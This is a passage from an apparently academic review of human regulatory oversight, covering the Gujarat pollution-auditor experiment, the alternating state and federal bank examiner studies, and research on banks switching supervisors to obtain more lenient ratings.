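The bonus for accuracy started a year after the rest of the reform. At the start of the first year, auditors in the new system were already reporting higher pollution than those in the old system, by about 0.22 standard deviations, so the reform had an effect before the bonus began. When the bonus started, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus worked, provided that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

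Re-checking may also have worked by itself. After the colleges checked plants in the old system, those plants' auditors began to report more accurately at other old-system plants. These other plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the only part of the reform that applied to them was the possibility of a second reading. Duflo and colleagues treat this evidence as tentative.

Higher pay probably didn't make auditors honest just by making them better off. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more violations at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. Extra income should have affected a firm's reports at both kinds of plant. The comparison also shows that the new system didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. The fee may still have mattered in other ways, since the old price didn't cover the cost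 of the work and a better-paid auditor has more to lose from being caught.

The data can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effect of payment out of the central pool. Each probably depends on the other, because an auditor paid from a pool but chosen by the plant would still want a reputation for leniency, and a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to please the plant if it controlled the fee.

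The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to real oversight than a game with students, because professional auditors reported on real factories to a regulator that could shut the factories down. But the auditors all served one regulator, and the experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Choosing overseers and keeping them apart

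Comparing the settings suggests that a second official is most useful when he or she has separate evidence and gains something by disagreeing.

| Study | Who chose the official | Contact between officials | What an official gained by breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Experimenter | Messages after a disagreement | Little; the official lost a share of the bribe |
| Ryvkin and Serra | Applicant | Allowed in some sessions | The applicant's business |
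| Olken and Barron | Nobody; trucks passed every checkpoint | Unknown, but prices suggest little coordination | Nothing |
| Duflo and colleagues | Researchers | None arranged; re-checks came without warning | Higher pay for accuracy in the second year |

Contact between officials did the most harm in the Munich experiment, where every financial argument they could make to each other favoured taking the bribe. Officials in Ryvkin and Serra's experiment could also talk, but each could profit by breaking the agreement, and the agreements didn't last. Keeping overseers apart may therefore matter less if each is rewarded for exposing what the other missed. None of these experiments tested that directly by varying both contact and rewards.

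In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the re-checks were independent because of how the researchers set up the work. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they would never compete with the auditors for clients or need a favour from the plants they visited. They took their own measurements and did not have to agree on a joint report. An official who only countersigns a colleague's findings has none of these advantages.

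The freedom to choose an official had opposite effects in the two settings, where those choosing wanted different things from the official. Applicants who wanted a lawful permit used this freedom to avoid extortion. Polluting plants that could choose their auditor got cheap reports with false readings, even though there were many auditors and the rules limited how long a plant could keep each one. The same incentive could affect banks that choose their supervisors, although a bank supervisor is a public agency and doesn't sell its reports.

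Taking the choice of auditor away from firms has a drawback when the auditor needs time to understand the firm. An auditor can measure a chimney's emissions in a day, but learning a large company's books may take months. For such work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That would also give the auditor and the company more time to learn whether they can trust each other with a side deal. The pairs in Munich learned this in fewer than ten rounds.

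## Banks examined in turn by state and federal supervisors

An American bank can choose its charter, but a bank with a state charter usually can't choose whether a state or a federal examiner comes next, because the two take turns on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) used this schedule to compare how strictly state and federal examiners treated the same bank. The study gives unusually direct evidence of how two regulators behave when they have the same job.

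### The rotation

Since 1991, federal law has required supervisors to examine each bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small. The Riegle Act of 1994 led to rules that let a state examination replace one by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in one year, and nothing in the Act suggests it was trying to prevent capture. The arrangement matters to most of the industry because 79% of banks have state charters, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS).

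Comparing banks that have different supervisors reveals little about the supervisors, because the banks chose them. If risky banks seek out lenient supervisors, their later troubles may be due to their own riskiness rather than the supervision. Under the rotation, which supervisor examines a bank next doesn't depend on the bank's wishes or condition. A bank in slow decline will be a little worse at every examination, whoever conducts it, so over thousands of banks the decline should affect state and federal ratings equally.

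CAMELS ratings are confidential, but two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve System, which keeps records of all the agencies' examinations. The main sample has 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination take part in the rotation, so the results concern banks, most of them small, that had recently looked healthy. The FDIC alternated with the states only at banks with less than $250 million in assets. It examined larger banks jointly with the state, with one agency in the lead. Leaving out the larger banks did not change the results.

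At the start of 1996, the banks under federal examiners looked much like those under state examiners. Among banks that the FDIC shared with the states, the average rating was 1.54 in one group and 1.55 in the other. The main comparison doesn't depend on this similarity because it compares each bank's ratings from federal examiners with its ratings from state examiners, after adjusting for conditions common to all banks in each quarter.

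### What changed with the examiner

On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings were 0.095 points worse on average when a federal agency led the examination. This gap is meaningful because most examinations leave the rating unchanged, and it is about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's ratings. If every disagreement were by one point, the gap would amount to a worse rating at roughly one in ten federally led examinations. The gap was almost identical for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. It was widest for the quality of a bank's management (0.119), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057).

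| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades of Federal Reserve members | 476 | 179 | 73% |
| Downgrades of other state banks | 3,189 | 2,102 | 60% |
| All downgrades | 3,665 | 2,281 | 62% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 | 844 | 69% |
| All upgrades | 1,332 | 1,619 | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues say that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The ratio from the counts is 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the level at which supervisors start to have real concerns about a bank.

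A bank's first federal examination worsened its rating by an average of 0.07 points, and the next state examination brought it back to within 0.02 points of where it had started. The average rating across all banks followed a saw-tooth pattern, though few individual banks' ratings would have risen and fallen so regularly.

Banks' own accounts also changed with the examiner.

| Measure | Average | Change under federal examiners |
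|---|---|---|
| Loans at least 90 days overdue or no longer accruing interest | 1.16% of loans | +0.04 points |
| Loans at least 30 days overdue or no longer accruing interest | 2.66% of loans | +0.04 points |
| Core capital | 10.4% of assets | +0.05 points |
| Return on assets | 0.96% | −0.02 points |
| Loan growth | 2.96% | No significant change |

Banks probably admitted to losses they already had, mostly on real estate, since a federal examination is unlikely to make good loans go bad within a year. The changes are small, at 3% to 5% of the normal variation within a bank, and the evidence for higher capital is weaker than the evidence for the other changes. Some of the adjustments began in the two quarters before a federal examination, because banks knew which supervisor was coming next. If banks fixed problems before the stricter examiner arrived, the true difference in strictness is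 larger than the gap in ratings.

### Whether the stricter examiners were right

Federal examiners' stricter ratings could be needlessly harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues checked whether banks did worse where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, and found that they did. In states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 40% wider. The gap was also wider in states where banks had repaid less of their government aid from the 2008 financial rescue by September 2012, and in states where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at deeper discounts.

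The evidence for these relationships is weaker when the regression includes all the measures together. Neither the failure rate nor the repayment of aid then has a statistically significant relationship with the gap, though the discount on assets and the share of "problem banks" (those rated 4 or 5) still do. But overly harsh federal examiners would have both widened the gap and increased the share of problem banks. Failures and sale prices don't have this flaw, because they depend less directly on an examiner's opinion.

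A second test, which followed individual banks, found that a bank was more likely to become a problem bank later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had. A gap one standard deviation larger raised the likelihood by 40%, after allowing for the bank's earlier ratings and for how much the two examiners had disagreed in either direction. This makes it less likely that the gap only reflected how hard complicated banks are for any examiner to rate.

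Most likely, federal examiners acted on weaknesses that state examiners missed or excused. The study can't prove that leniency caused failures, because lenient regulators weren't randomly assigned to states. Agarwal and colleagues also concede that the ideal number of problem banks isn't zero, since a banking system that takes no risks would lend too little. They found no fall in loan growth under federal examiners, at least in the short run. More basically, it is uncertain how much ratings add to what is already known. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) write that there is still little direct evidence on whether examiners learn anything beyond public information.

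### Why state examiners were more lenient

Local unemployment had the largest effect of the explanations Agarwal and colleagues favour. A rise of one standard deviation widened the gap by about half, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about a fifth. State regulators may have been reluctant to be strict with banks when closures would reduce local jobs and lending. But the data show only the difference between the two examiners, so federal examiners may instead have become harsher in bad times.

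Resources also seemed to matter, though less. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training and had more examiners with over five years' experience. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to supervised assets made a difference.

To test for a revolving door, Agarwal and colleagues collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and worked out how many in each state had moved to jobs in finance. States with more of these moves had stricter examiners, the opposite of what would be expected if the hope of such a job made examiners lenient. They took this to mean that banks and other firms hired from the states with the best examiners. But if so, the number of moves reflects both examiners' skill and the temptation of a finance job, and a large effect of skill could hide a smaller effect of temptation.

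Convictions of public officials, a ranking of states' integrity laws and a score for the quality of their institutions were all unrelated to leniency. States with higher public spending per person, however, had much wider gaps, an effect about as large as that of unemployment. The researchers included spending as a possible sign of an environment that favours corruption, but declined to draw that conclusion. This seems fair, because a state can spend a lot for many honest reasons.

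State examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks. This could be because large banks pay higher fees, employ more people, are harder to understand or can more easily leave for another regulator, so the finding doesn't help to choose between the explanations.

The tests compare states with each other, so they would miss a temptation that was equally strong everywhere. They are still evidence against relying only on models like Laffont and Martimort's, in which regulators accept payment to hide what they find. An examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect a town's jobs isn't being paid, so the most the bank could offer doesn't show how large a payment would be needed to get an honest report, and investigators looking for bribes would find none. An examiner who doesn't recognise a bad loan has no finding to hide and needs training. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, neither case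 is capture unless the banks caused it.

A second regulator can still help protect the public because the two regulators have different priorities. Federal examiners answer to national agencies, so a slump in one state is less likely to make them lenient. This protection would be weaker in a national recession. When Europe was designing a joint system of national and European bank supervision, Agarwal and colleagues suggested setting triggers that would bring in the more distant supervisor in hard times, especially for large banks.

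### The state supervisors' objections

The state supervisors' association criticized the January 2012 version of the study in a letter to its authors (CSBS 2012). The association acknowledged that it could not challenge the statistical method because it had no comparable access to the ratings, but it disputed the conclusions and complained that nobody had asked state regulators for their view.

Its main objection was that state and federal examinations aren't independent. The agencies discuss their findings, often send staff to each other's examinations, and agree on the ratings in joint examinations. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made the same point to American Banker. Rehm's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports her saying that the alternation comes down to who signs the report and talks to the banker.

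However, if the agencies agreed on every rating, there would be no gap between the ratings each one signed. Coordination should make the two sets of ratings more alike, so the measured gap is probably smaller than the real difference. The objection would be stronger if the agencies put federal examiners in charge whenever they expected a downgrade. CSBS did say that both agencies take part when they expect one. But the study excluded targeted and concurrent examinations, and its results held when the researchers also dropped the larger banks with joint examinations or the unusually short intervals between examiners.

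Bill Haraf, California's banking commissioner, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, replied that such changes shouldn't consistently favour one side over 15 years. Seru's answer is convincing because state and federal examiners follow each other equally often.

The CSBS letter was right about some other things. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had written that ratings do not change between examinations. CSBS pointed out that supervisors often downgraded banks from their desks during the financial crisis, and the 2013 version says that ratings rarely change. CSBS also called the suggestion that banks had captured state regulators insulting and unsupported. The 2012 abstract had offered capture as a partial explanation, mainly because state examiners were more lenient towards the large banks that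 pay the highest fees. Seru told Rehm that this evidence wasn't conclusive, and the 2013 version reports no support for corruption. That version still uses the failure of Washington Mutual, which had no state regulator, as an example, although the letter had criticised this too.

The claim about upgrades also changed between versions. CSBS noted that in the 2012 version, the FDIC was more likely than state examiners both to downgrade and to upgrade state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, which made up 86% of the observations. In that version, states did not systematically overturn federal decisions. In the 2013 version, state examiners made 54% of the upgrades at those banks and partly reversed the federal downgrades. The downgrade result changed much less, with the FDIC's share falling from 65% to 60% and the Federal Reserve's from 76% to 73%. The evidence that federal examiners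 are stricter is therefore firmer than the evidence that states reverse their decisions.

CSBS also disputed that the harsher rating must be correct, and argued that state examiners' local knowledge can balance a federal agency's national view. The evidence on failures and asset sales partly answers these objections. The final version's abstract is more cautious than the 2013 one, stating that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

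Haraf thought the paper was biased because two of its authors worked for Federal Reserve Banks. Seru replied that outsiders could not have used the confidential ratings without such colleagues, and that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the paper. By April 2013 one of the two, Sumit Agarwal, had moved to the National University of Singapore. The gap was the same size for the FDIC, which is somewhat reassuring because Federal Reserve economists had less reason to flatter that agency. But they might still have favoured federal supervision in general, and critics without access to the ratings can't check the results.

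### A second look or a weaker one

CSBS described shared supervision as a system of checks and balances against both laxity and excessive zeal. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the lenient regulator weakened the strict regulator's control. Both descriptions can be true because each compares alternating supervision with something different.

Suppose a federal examiner catches a certain weakness 60% of the time and a state examiner independently catches it 40% of the time.

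| Who examines the bank each year | Caught at the first yearly examination | Caught within two years |
|---|---|---|
| State examiner only | 40% | 64% |
| State and federal examiners in turn | 50% on average | 76% |
| Federal examiner only | 60% | 84% |
| Both | 76% | 94% |

Alternating state and federal examiners is better than leaving the bank to the state alone, but worse than sending the federal examiner every year. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a weakness stays on record once an examiner has found it. If the next examiner moves the rating back up before the bank has fixed the problem, alternation helps less than the figures show.

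The Riegle Act let researchers test the second comparison. State banks had both federal and state oversight in every period until the rotation began, and then had one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues followed banks for eight quarters before and after the change, and matched each with a similar national bank or savings bank whose supervision had changed little. Some states had started alternating before 1994, so the researchers took each bank's starting date from its examination record.

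Relative to their matches, the state banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points after alternation began. The share of loans they reported as at least 30 days overdue fell by 0.18 percentage points, and their running costs fell too. Their capital and profits did not change significantly. Agarwal and colleagues interpreted the better ratings as a sign of more lenient supervision, because they assumed that the stricter agency's view had prevailed when both were present.

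In terms of the earlier bribery models, a bank now had to satisfy only the examiner whose turn it was, rather than both. But alternation also reduced examination overall, so the test can't separate the effect of a softer examiner from the effect of fewer visits. The results still suggest that a government loses some of the second regulator's protection when it replaces joint oversight with alternating oversight.

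No bank in the study went from state supervision alone to alternation, so the study could not directly test whether alternation is better, but the downgrades suggest that it is. Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades from a rating of 1 or 2 to 3 or worse. Without federal examinations, many of the downgraded banks would probably have kept a good rating for longer.

Agarwal and colleagues considered whether alternating exams might divide the work efficiently, with a quick state exam between thorough federal ones. They thought this unlikely, because a less thorough examiner would have little reason to reverse a thorough one's downgrades, or to become more lenient just when banks were in trouble. The first argument depends on the less certain finding about upgrades.

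A single agency can also rotate its own supervisors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has urged the FDIC to move certain case managers between banks periodically, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. This would weaken personal ties between a supervisor and a bank, but it would do less to counter pressures on a whole agency, such as a state banking department's concern for local jobs.

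### Longer gaps between examinations

Alternating between state and federal supervisors matters more when each turn lasts longer. From 2007 until the end of the study, a state bank needed less than $500 million in assets to qualify for the 18-month examination cycle. The limit later rose to $1 billion (Shearman & Sterling, *Interim Final Rule Expanding 18 Month Exam Cycle*) and then to $3 billion (RegReport, *Interim final rules apply 18-month exam cycle to banks under $3 billion*, 2018).

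In September 2026, federal agencies raised the asset limit for the 18-month exam cycle again, to $6 billion, to carry out a new housing law. Banks must be well managed and well capitalized to qualify, and supervisors will keep monitoring them remotely between visits (OCC, *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks*, joint announcement, 2026). As many as 188 banks may be eligible (Sanneh, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, 2026).

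If state and federal examiners alternate, lengthening a bank's examination cycle from 12 to 18 months has a federal agency leading an examination every three years instead of every two. A lenient state rating can therefore stand six months longer. With the detection rates in the example above, the chance of catching a weakness within three years falls from about 88% to 76%.

Federal examiners may also be less strict than they were between 1996 and 2010. In 2025, all three federal agencies announced plans to concentrate on direct threats to a bank's stability, such as low capital and bad loans (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Bank Exam Changes Spell Biggest Overhaul Since 2008 Crisis*, 2025). The OCC and the FDIC finalized their new standards in August 2026 (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). State and federal examiners used to disagree most about the quality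 of management. If federal examiners now give it less weight, their ratings may move closer to the states', and federal exams would then add less protection than they did in the study.

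## Statistical studies of banks that choose their supervisor

A state bank can escape the rotation between state and federal examiners by taking a national charter, and a national bank can leave the OCC by taking a state one. Economists have used these moves to test whether supervisors go easy on banks to attract or keep them. The two main American studies seem to disagree. In one, banks that changed supervisor became more profitable and failed no more often. In the other, banks that switched got better ratings than similar banks that stayed, but failed more often than other banks with the same rating.

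### What a supervisor loses when a bank leaves

A supervisor funded by fees can lose a lot of money when a single bank switches charters. When Chase Manhattan merged with Chemical Bank in 1995 and chose a state charter, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. The bank's successor returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, and New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, cites both moves as a reason an agency might ease the burden on its banks. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, adds that at least 42 of 54 state and territorial banking departments get some or all of their funding from such fees.

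Few banks have that much leverage. Under the OCC's 2012 fee schedule, a bank with $50 million in assets paid about $31,000 a year, too little for its loss to matter much to the agency. About 94% of the switches that Rosen counted were by banks with less than $1 billion in assets, and Rezende's study of ratings excludes banks with more than $500 million. Both studies therefore provide little evidence about the banks whose loss a supervisor would fear most.

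Fees can also encourage strictness. Starting in 2001, the OCC charged banks rated 3 50 percent more than well-rated banks, and banks rated 4 or 5 twice as much. A bad rating therefore increases the OCC's revenue if the bank stays, but reduces it if the bank leaves because of the rating.

A healthy bank can switch supervisors quickly. It needs approval from the new supervisor but not the old one, and Rosen reports that approval usually takes 15 to 30 days. Managers typically say they switched to gain new powers, cut the cost of regulation or expand across the country. Chase, for example, switched its Delaware bank to a new supervisor in 1990 so that it could sell insurance.

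A bank may also hope for a more sympathetic examiner. The written rules differ little between charters, but supervisors also rely on soft information, which is hard to reduce to figures. Hirtle and Kovner (2020), in *Bank Supervision*, a review of the research, describe the use of such information as one of the main theoretical reasons for having supervisors. Two honest examiners can read the same accounts and disagree about whether the managers are competent, so a bank that expects a poor judgment from one has a reason to try the other.

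### Higher profits after a switch

Rosen counted 2,298 instances of a bank changing its main federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, about 85 a year. Roughly one bank in nine switched at least once. His count includes state banks that moved between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC while keeping their charters.

His main results exclude switches made in the year of a merger or the year after, which were a third of all switches. When two banks with different supervisors merge, the new bank has to pick one, so its choice may reveal little about what it wanted. The cost of combining two banks can also depress profits for years.

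Before switching, these banks earned the same return on assets as banks that never switched. They looked slightly riskier in most respects, with less equity (8.7% of assets compared with 9.2%) and more of their money in loans, although they had written off fewer loans.

Rosen then compared each switching bank with similar banks that had not switched. The table gives the changes from the year before a switch to five years after it.

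| Measure | Switched 1977–1991 | Switched 1992–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | No significant change | +0.21 points |
| Return relative to its volatility | No significant change | +0.10 |
| Equity as a share of assets | −0.32 points | −0.63 points |
| Loans written off | −0.15 points | +0.19 points |

The increase in profits after 1991 is large compared with the 0.93% the average switching bank had been earning on its assets. Lower fees can't explain much of it. Under the 2012 fee schedules, a California bank with $50 million in assets would have saved about $10,600 a year by choosing the state charter over the national one. That is 0.02% of its assets, a tenth of the average gain.

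Rosen sees the results as evidence of beneficial competition. Supervisors have reason to be too cautious, so some examiners may block sensible changes to avoid trouble. A bank that can leave such an examiner can earn more without taking more risk. The drop in equity fits this account less well, because a bank with less equity can earn more in good years and lose more in bad ones. After 1991, loan write-offs at banks that switched also rose relative to those at other banks, but Rosen attributes this to a large fall in write-offs at the banks that stayed.

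The case for beneficial competition therefore depends on whether banks that switch supervisors are more likely to fail. One of Rosen's two tests compared recent switchers with banks that had similar financial accounts but had never switched. Over the whole period, switchers were no more likely to fail, but among banks that switched after 1991, the odds of failing within five years were about twice as high.

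Rosen thought this comparison could mislead. If a bank becomes more profitable after switching, the test compares it with other highly profitable banks, which seldom fail. The bank could be safer than it was before the switch and still look risky by comparison. His second test therefore used each bank's accounts from the year of the switch to predict its chance of failing. For switches between 1992 and 2001, the predicted failure rate over five years was 0.30% and the actual rate was 0.17%.

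That is reassuring, but there were only 1,028 switches of any kind in those years, so a rate of 0.17% means that one or two banks failed. Numbers this small can't rule out a moderate increase in risk. Rosen's record of failures also ends in 2004, before the financial crisis.

### Better ratings after a switch

Rezende had access to confidential CAMELS ratings and studied examinations between 1993 and 2012. He counted only moves between national and state charters, which replace a bank's entire set of supervisors. The most important boundary is between ratings of 2 and 3, because most of the consequences of a poor rating begin at 3.

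| Charter a year before the examination | Upgraded from 3 if it kept its charter | Upgraded from 3 if it switched |
|---|---|---|
| National | About one third | About two thirds |
| State | About one third | About half |

The differences were even larger for banks rated 4 or 5, although few of those switched. Supervisors are supposed to be wary of accepting poorly rated banks, and under guidance from 2009, a bank should keep its existing rating when it converts.

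These figures don't prove favouritism. A new supervisor should accept only the strongest applicants, and strong banks rated 3 are the most likely to earn an upgrade anyway. Supervisors may also weigh the same facts differently, so that each bank tends to move to the supervisor whose methods suit it. A new supervisor may take longer to notice a bank's problems.

Rezende adjusted for the information in the banks' accounts and estimated that a typical national bank's chance of getting a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12% to 5% if it switched to a state charter. A typical state bank's chance fell from 13% to 4% if it switched to a national charter. A simpler statistical model put the drops at about five and four percentage points, respectively.

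Nearly all top-rated banks kept a rating of 1 or 2 whether or not they switched, but state banks were twice as likely to keep a 1 if they stayed. Switching thus tended to move banks towards 2, the most common rating, from both directions. An examiner who knows little about a bank that has just switched might give it the most common rating out of caution. That would produce this pattern without any wish to attract business, though weak banks would still benefit.

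Greater leniency by one group of supervisors does not easily explain the improvement in both directions. Agarwal and colleagues found state examiners more lenient than those from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. If leniency were the only cause, and the OCC resembled the other federal agencies, weak state banks should have done worse after moving to the OCC.

### Using fees to isolate the effect of switching

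To separate the effect of switching supervisors from the reasons for switching, a researcher needs an instrument, which is a factor that leads some banks to switch but doesn't affect their ratings in any other way. Rezende used the fees that banks pay their supervisors.

Differences in supervisory fees might help show whether switching supervisors affects a bank's rating. Under New York's 2012 fee schedule, a state bank with just under $50 million in assets paid about $13,000, while one just over that threshold paid about $37,000. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, would have charged either bank about $31,000. A state charter was therefore much cheaper below the threshold and somewhat more expensive above it, even though two banks on either side could be almost identical. If fees alone lead one of them to switch and it then gets a better rating,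 the switch is the likely cause.

A bank's actual fee is not a valid instrument, because the OCC charges poorly rated banks more. Rezende instead calculated what each bank would have paid under either charter if fees depended only on size. He also controlled for a smooth relationship between size and ratings, so that the variation he used would come from jumps and bends in the fee schedules and from differences between states and years.

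Fees influenced banks' decisions. When the OCC's fees rose relative to a state's by a typical amount, about 15 cents per $1,000 of assets, the share of national banks leaving each year rose from 1.59% to 2.22%. When a state's fees rose relative to the OCC's by a similar amount, the share of state banks leaving rose from 0.26% to 0.89%.

This method gave a much larger estimated effect on ratings. A typical bank's chance of being rated 3 or worse fell from 12% to almost zero if it left the OCC, and from 14% to almost zero if it left its state supervisor. Rezende concluded that banks that switched were weaker than their accounts suggested, so the simpler estimates had understated how much switching improved their ratings.

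There is good reason to doubt the size of this effect. Rezende uses a bivariate probit to estimate the decision to switch and the rating together. The model assumes that the unobserved influences on both follow a joint normal distribution, and this assumption can produce an estimate even without an instrument. Rezende acknowledges that it accounts for most of the difference between his larger and smaller estimates.

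In his own results, the OCC's fees had no measurable effect on whether state banks switched. Using those fees as the only instrument should therefore provide almost no information about the effect of switching, yet the model still estimated a fall of 14 percentage points. Adding the states' fees, which did affect whether these banks switched, more than halved the margin of error but left the estimate where it was. Much of the estimate therefore seems to come from the assumed distribution.

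Another warning sign is that, in the version using both sets of fees, the estimated correlation for state banks between the unobserved reasons for switching and the unobserved causes of bad ratings was 1.000, the highest value possible. Taken literally, this means that everything unobserved that made a state bank more likely to switch also made its rating worse. That is implausible, because banks also switch to sell insurance or to suit a parent company. The data contained few switches, since a switching rate of 0.26% implies only about 120 among the 45,635 examinations of state banks.

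The instrument would also fail if fees affected ratings directly. Suppose a supervisor is more lenient towards banks that pay it more. Ratings would then differ between banks on either side of a jump in the fee schedule, even if no bank switched supervisor. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines this link between how bank regulators are funded and how they behave. A study that uses fees to isolate the effect of switching has to assume that the link is weak, but the fear that supervisors will compete by being lenient rests partly on the link being strong.

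Banks that switched supervisors were several percentage points less likely to get a rating of 3 or worse than banks with similar accounts that stayed. This is the smaller of the two findings and the better supported. Rezende's instrument provides only weak evidence that switching caused the better ratings, and little reason to believe that switching makes a good rating nearly certain.

### Failures among banks with the same rating

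If new supervisors rate incoming banks too leniently, those banks should fail more often than others with the same rating. Rezende tested this with banks that switched charters between 2003 and 2006, just before the crisis. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, switchers failed by 2012 at about three times the rate of banks that had stayed. Among banks rated 2, the switchers' failure rate was about 50% higher.

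A broader test covered 1997 to 2012 and adjusted for each bank's finances and ratings. A bank that had switched supervisors in the previous four years was 2.7 times as likely to fail in a given year, with a risk of 0.74% rather than 0.27%.

When Rezende left out the ratings, switchers were still 2.2 times as likely to fail, though this estimate was not statistically significant. He took the stronger result with ratings included as support for his explanation. But the two estimates are fairly close, so lenient ratings may account for only part of the difference. Banks that switch may be riskier in ways that their accounts don't show and examiners don't detect, or they may take more risks after switching. Rezende cautions that the results don't show that switching causes failure.

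### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ in so many ways that it helps to set them side by side.

| | Rosen | Rezende |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 1977–2003 | 1993–2012 |
| What counts as a switch | A new main federal supervisor | A move between state and national charters |
| Switches around mergers | Left out of the main results | Included, with an adjustment for recent mergers |
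| Outcomes | Profits, accounting risk and failures | Ratings, and failures at a given rating |
| How the study handles banks' reasons for switching | Compares them with similar banks and with their own earlier accounts | Adjusts for their accounts and uses fees as an instrument |

Two of these differences probably matter little. Rosen repeated his analysis using only changes of charter and got much the same results. He looked separately at switches around mergers and found that profits rose after 1991 in those cases too, with no clear increase in risk.

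The outcomes matter more, because both findings could be true of the same bank. Suppose that 2% of banks rated 2 fail within five years, compared with 6% of banks rated 3. A bank that deserves a 3 changes supervisor, receives a 2 and carries on as before, so its chance of failing is still 6%. Rosen's second test would show that the switch had not made the bank riskier, while Rezende's test would show that it was three times as likely to fail as other banks rated 2.

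The public can lose even in this example, because a bank with an undeserved rating of 2 will receive fewer visits and less pressure to fix its problems. The harm may not become visible until a recession.

This also makes the difference in period important, because a bank that takes on extra risk can report higher profits for a decade before anyone learns whether it was well run. Few banks failed in the years Rosen could observe after the switches of the 1990s, while hundreds failed in the years Rezende covered. Even in Rosen's data, one of the two tests found that recent switchers were more likely to fail.

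A study could reconcile the results by following the banks that switched between 2002 and 2006 through the crisis. It would leave out mergers and use the banks' accounts from before the switch and their ratings from before and after it. If switchers failed more often than their earlier accounts predicted, the move probably allowed them to take more risk. If they failed only as often as those accounts predicted, but more often than their new ratings implied, the new supervisors had rated them too leniently. If neither was true, Rosen's favourable interpretation would be much more convincing.

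### Banks that want a demanding supervisor

Regulators can attract banks by being lax only if banks prefer lax supervision, and some have reasons not to. An OCC (2020) paper on national charters between 1863 and 1913 argues that some founders chose them because the national system was stricter, which made a promise to run a safe bank more believable. The OCC grants national charters, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Depositors then also had more reason to care about a bank's safety, because federal deposit insurance did not yet exist.

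Modern shareholders may value strictness as well. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's remote surveillance of banks. The affected banks' ratio of market value to book value of equity fell by 7%. These banks also managed their reported earnings more aggressively and appeared to spend more on internal audits. Shareholders had apparently been relying on the supervisor to monitor managers. But managers usually lead the choice of charter, and they may like the weaker supervision that worries their shareholders.

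New banks have no bad rating to escape, so their choice of charter gives further evidence of why banks prefer one supervisor to another. Whalen (2010) studied more than 1,600 banks founded between 1998 and 2008 and found a persistent shift from national to state charters after 2003. National banks were less likely to enter a market where the national charter carried a greater supervisory disadvantage. Some of the movement towards state charters may reflect a wish to save money rather than a hope of lenient ratings, because the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in effect subsidise state banks by not charging them for examinations.

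### When governments change the supervisor

Governments sometimes move banks to a new supervisor whether the banks want it or not. Studying these cases avoids the problem that banks otherwise choose when to switch and where to go.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen savings banks, and the OCC and the FDIC took over supervising its banks the following year. *The Death of a Regulator*, by João Granja and Christian Leuz, compares these banks with others that had been under the OCC or the FDIC all along. Supervision of the transferred banks became stricter, yet they increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%.

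The increase in lending under stricter supervisors is some evidence against the view that lenient supervision helps borrowers. Granja and Leuz suggest that the new supervisors made the banks fix poor management and lending practices. The increase was concentrated in banks with plenty of capital, so the result may not apply to weak banks during a crisis. It also doesn't show that the banks became less risky, which would take longer to observe.

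The euro area made a similar change in 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of the largest banks and left smaller ones to national authorities. In *Supranational Supervision*, Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared how much capital different banks had to hold against loans to the same company. Banks under the ECB had to hold more. National authorities had treated larger banks more favourably, and the ECB removed that advantage.

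The European reform also had drawbacks. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that were still under national supervision. This resembles regulatory arbitrage, except that loans rather than banks changed supervisor. The large banks' risk models also became less informative, and companies that depended on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and invested less.

Both reforms support Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that a more distant supervisor can resist pressures that a closer one gives in to. Neither shows that one supervisor is better than two, because the savings banks moved from one agency to others, and the European Central Bank works in teams with national authorities.

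### Lending across borders

A bank can also escape strict rules by moving business abroad, without changing its charter. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found that banks sent more money to countries with lighter regulation than their own. The relationship was much stronger when the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well, evidently because light rules weren't enough to attract banks to places where they might not get their money back.

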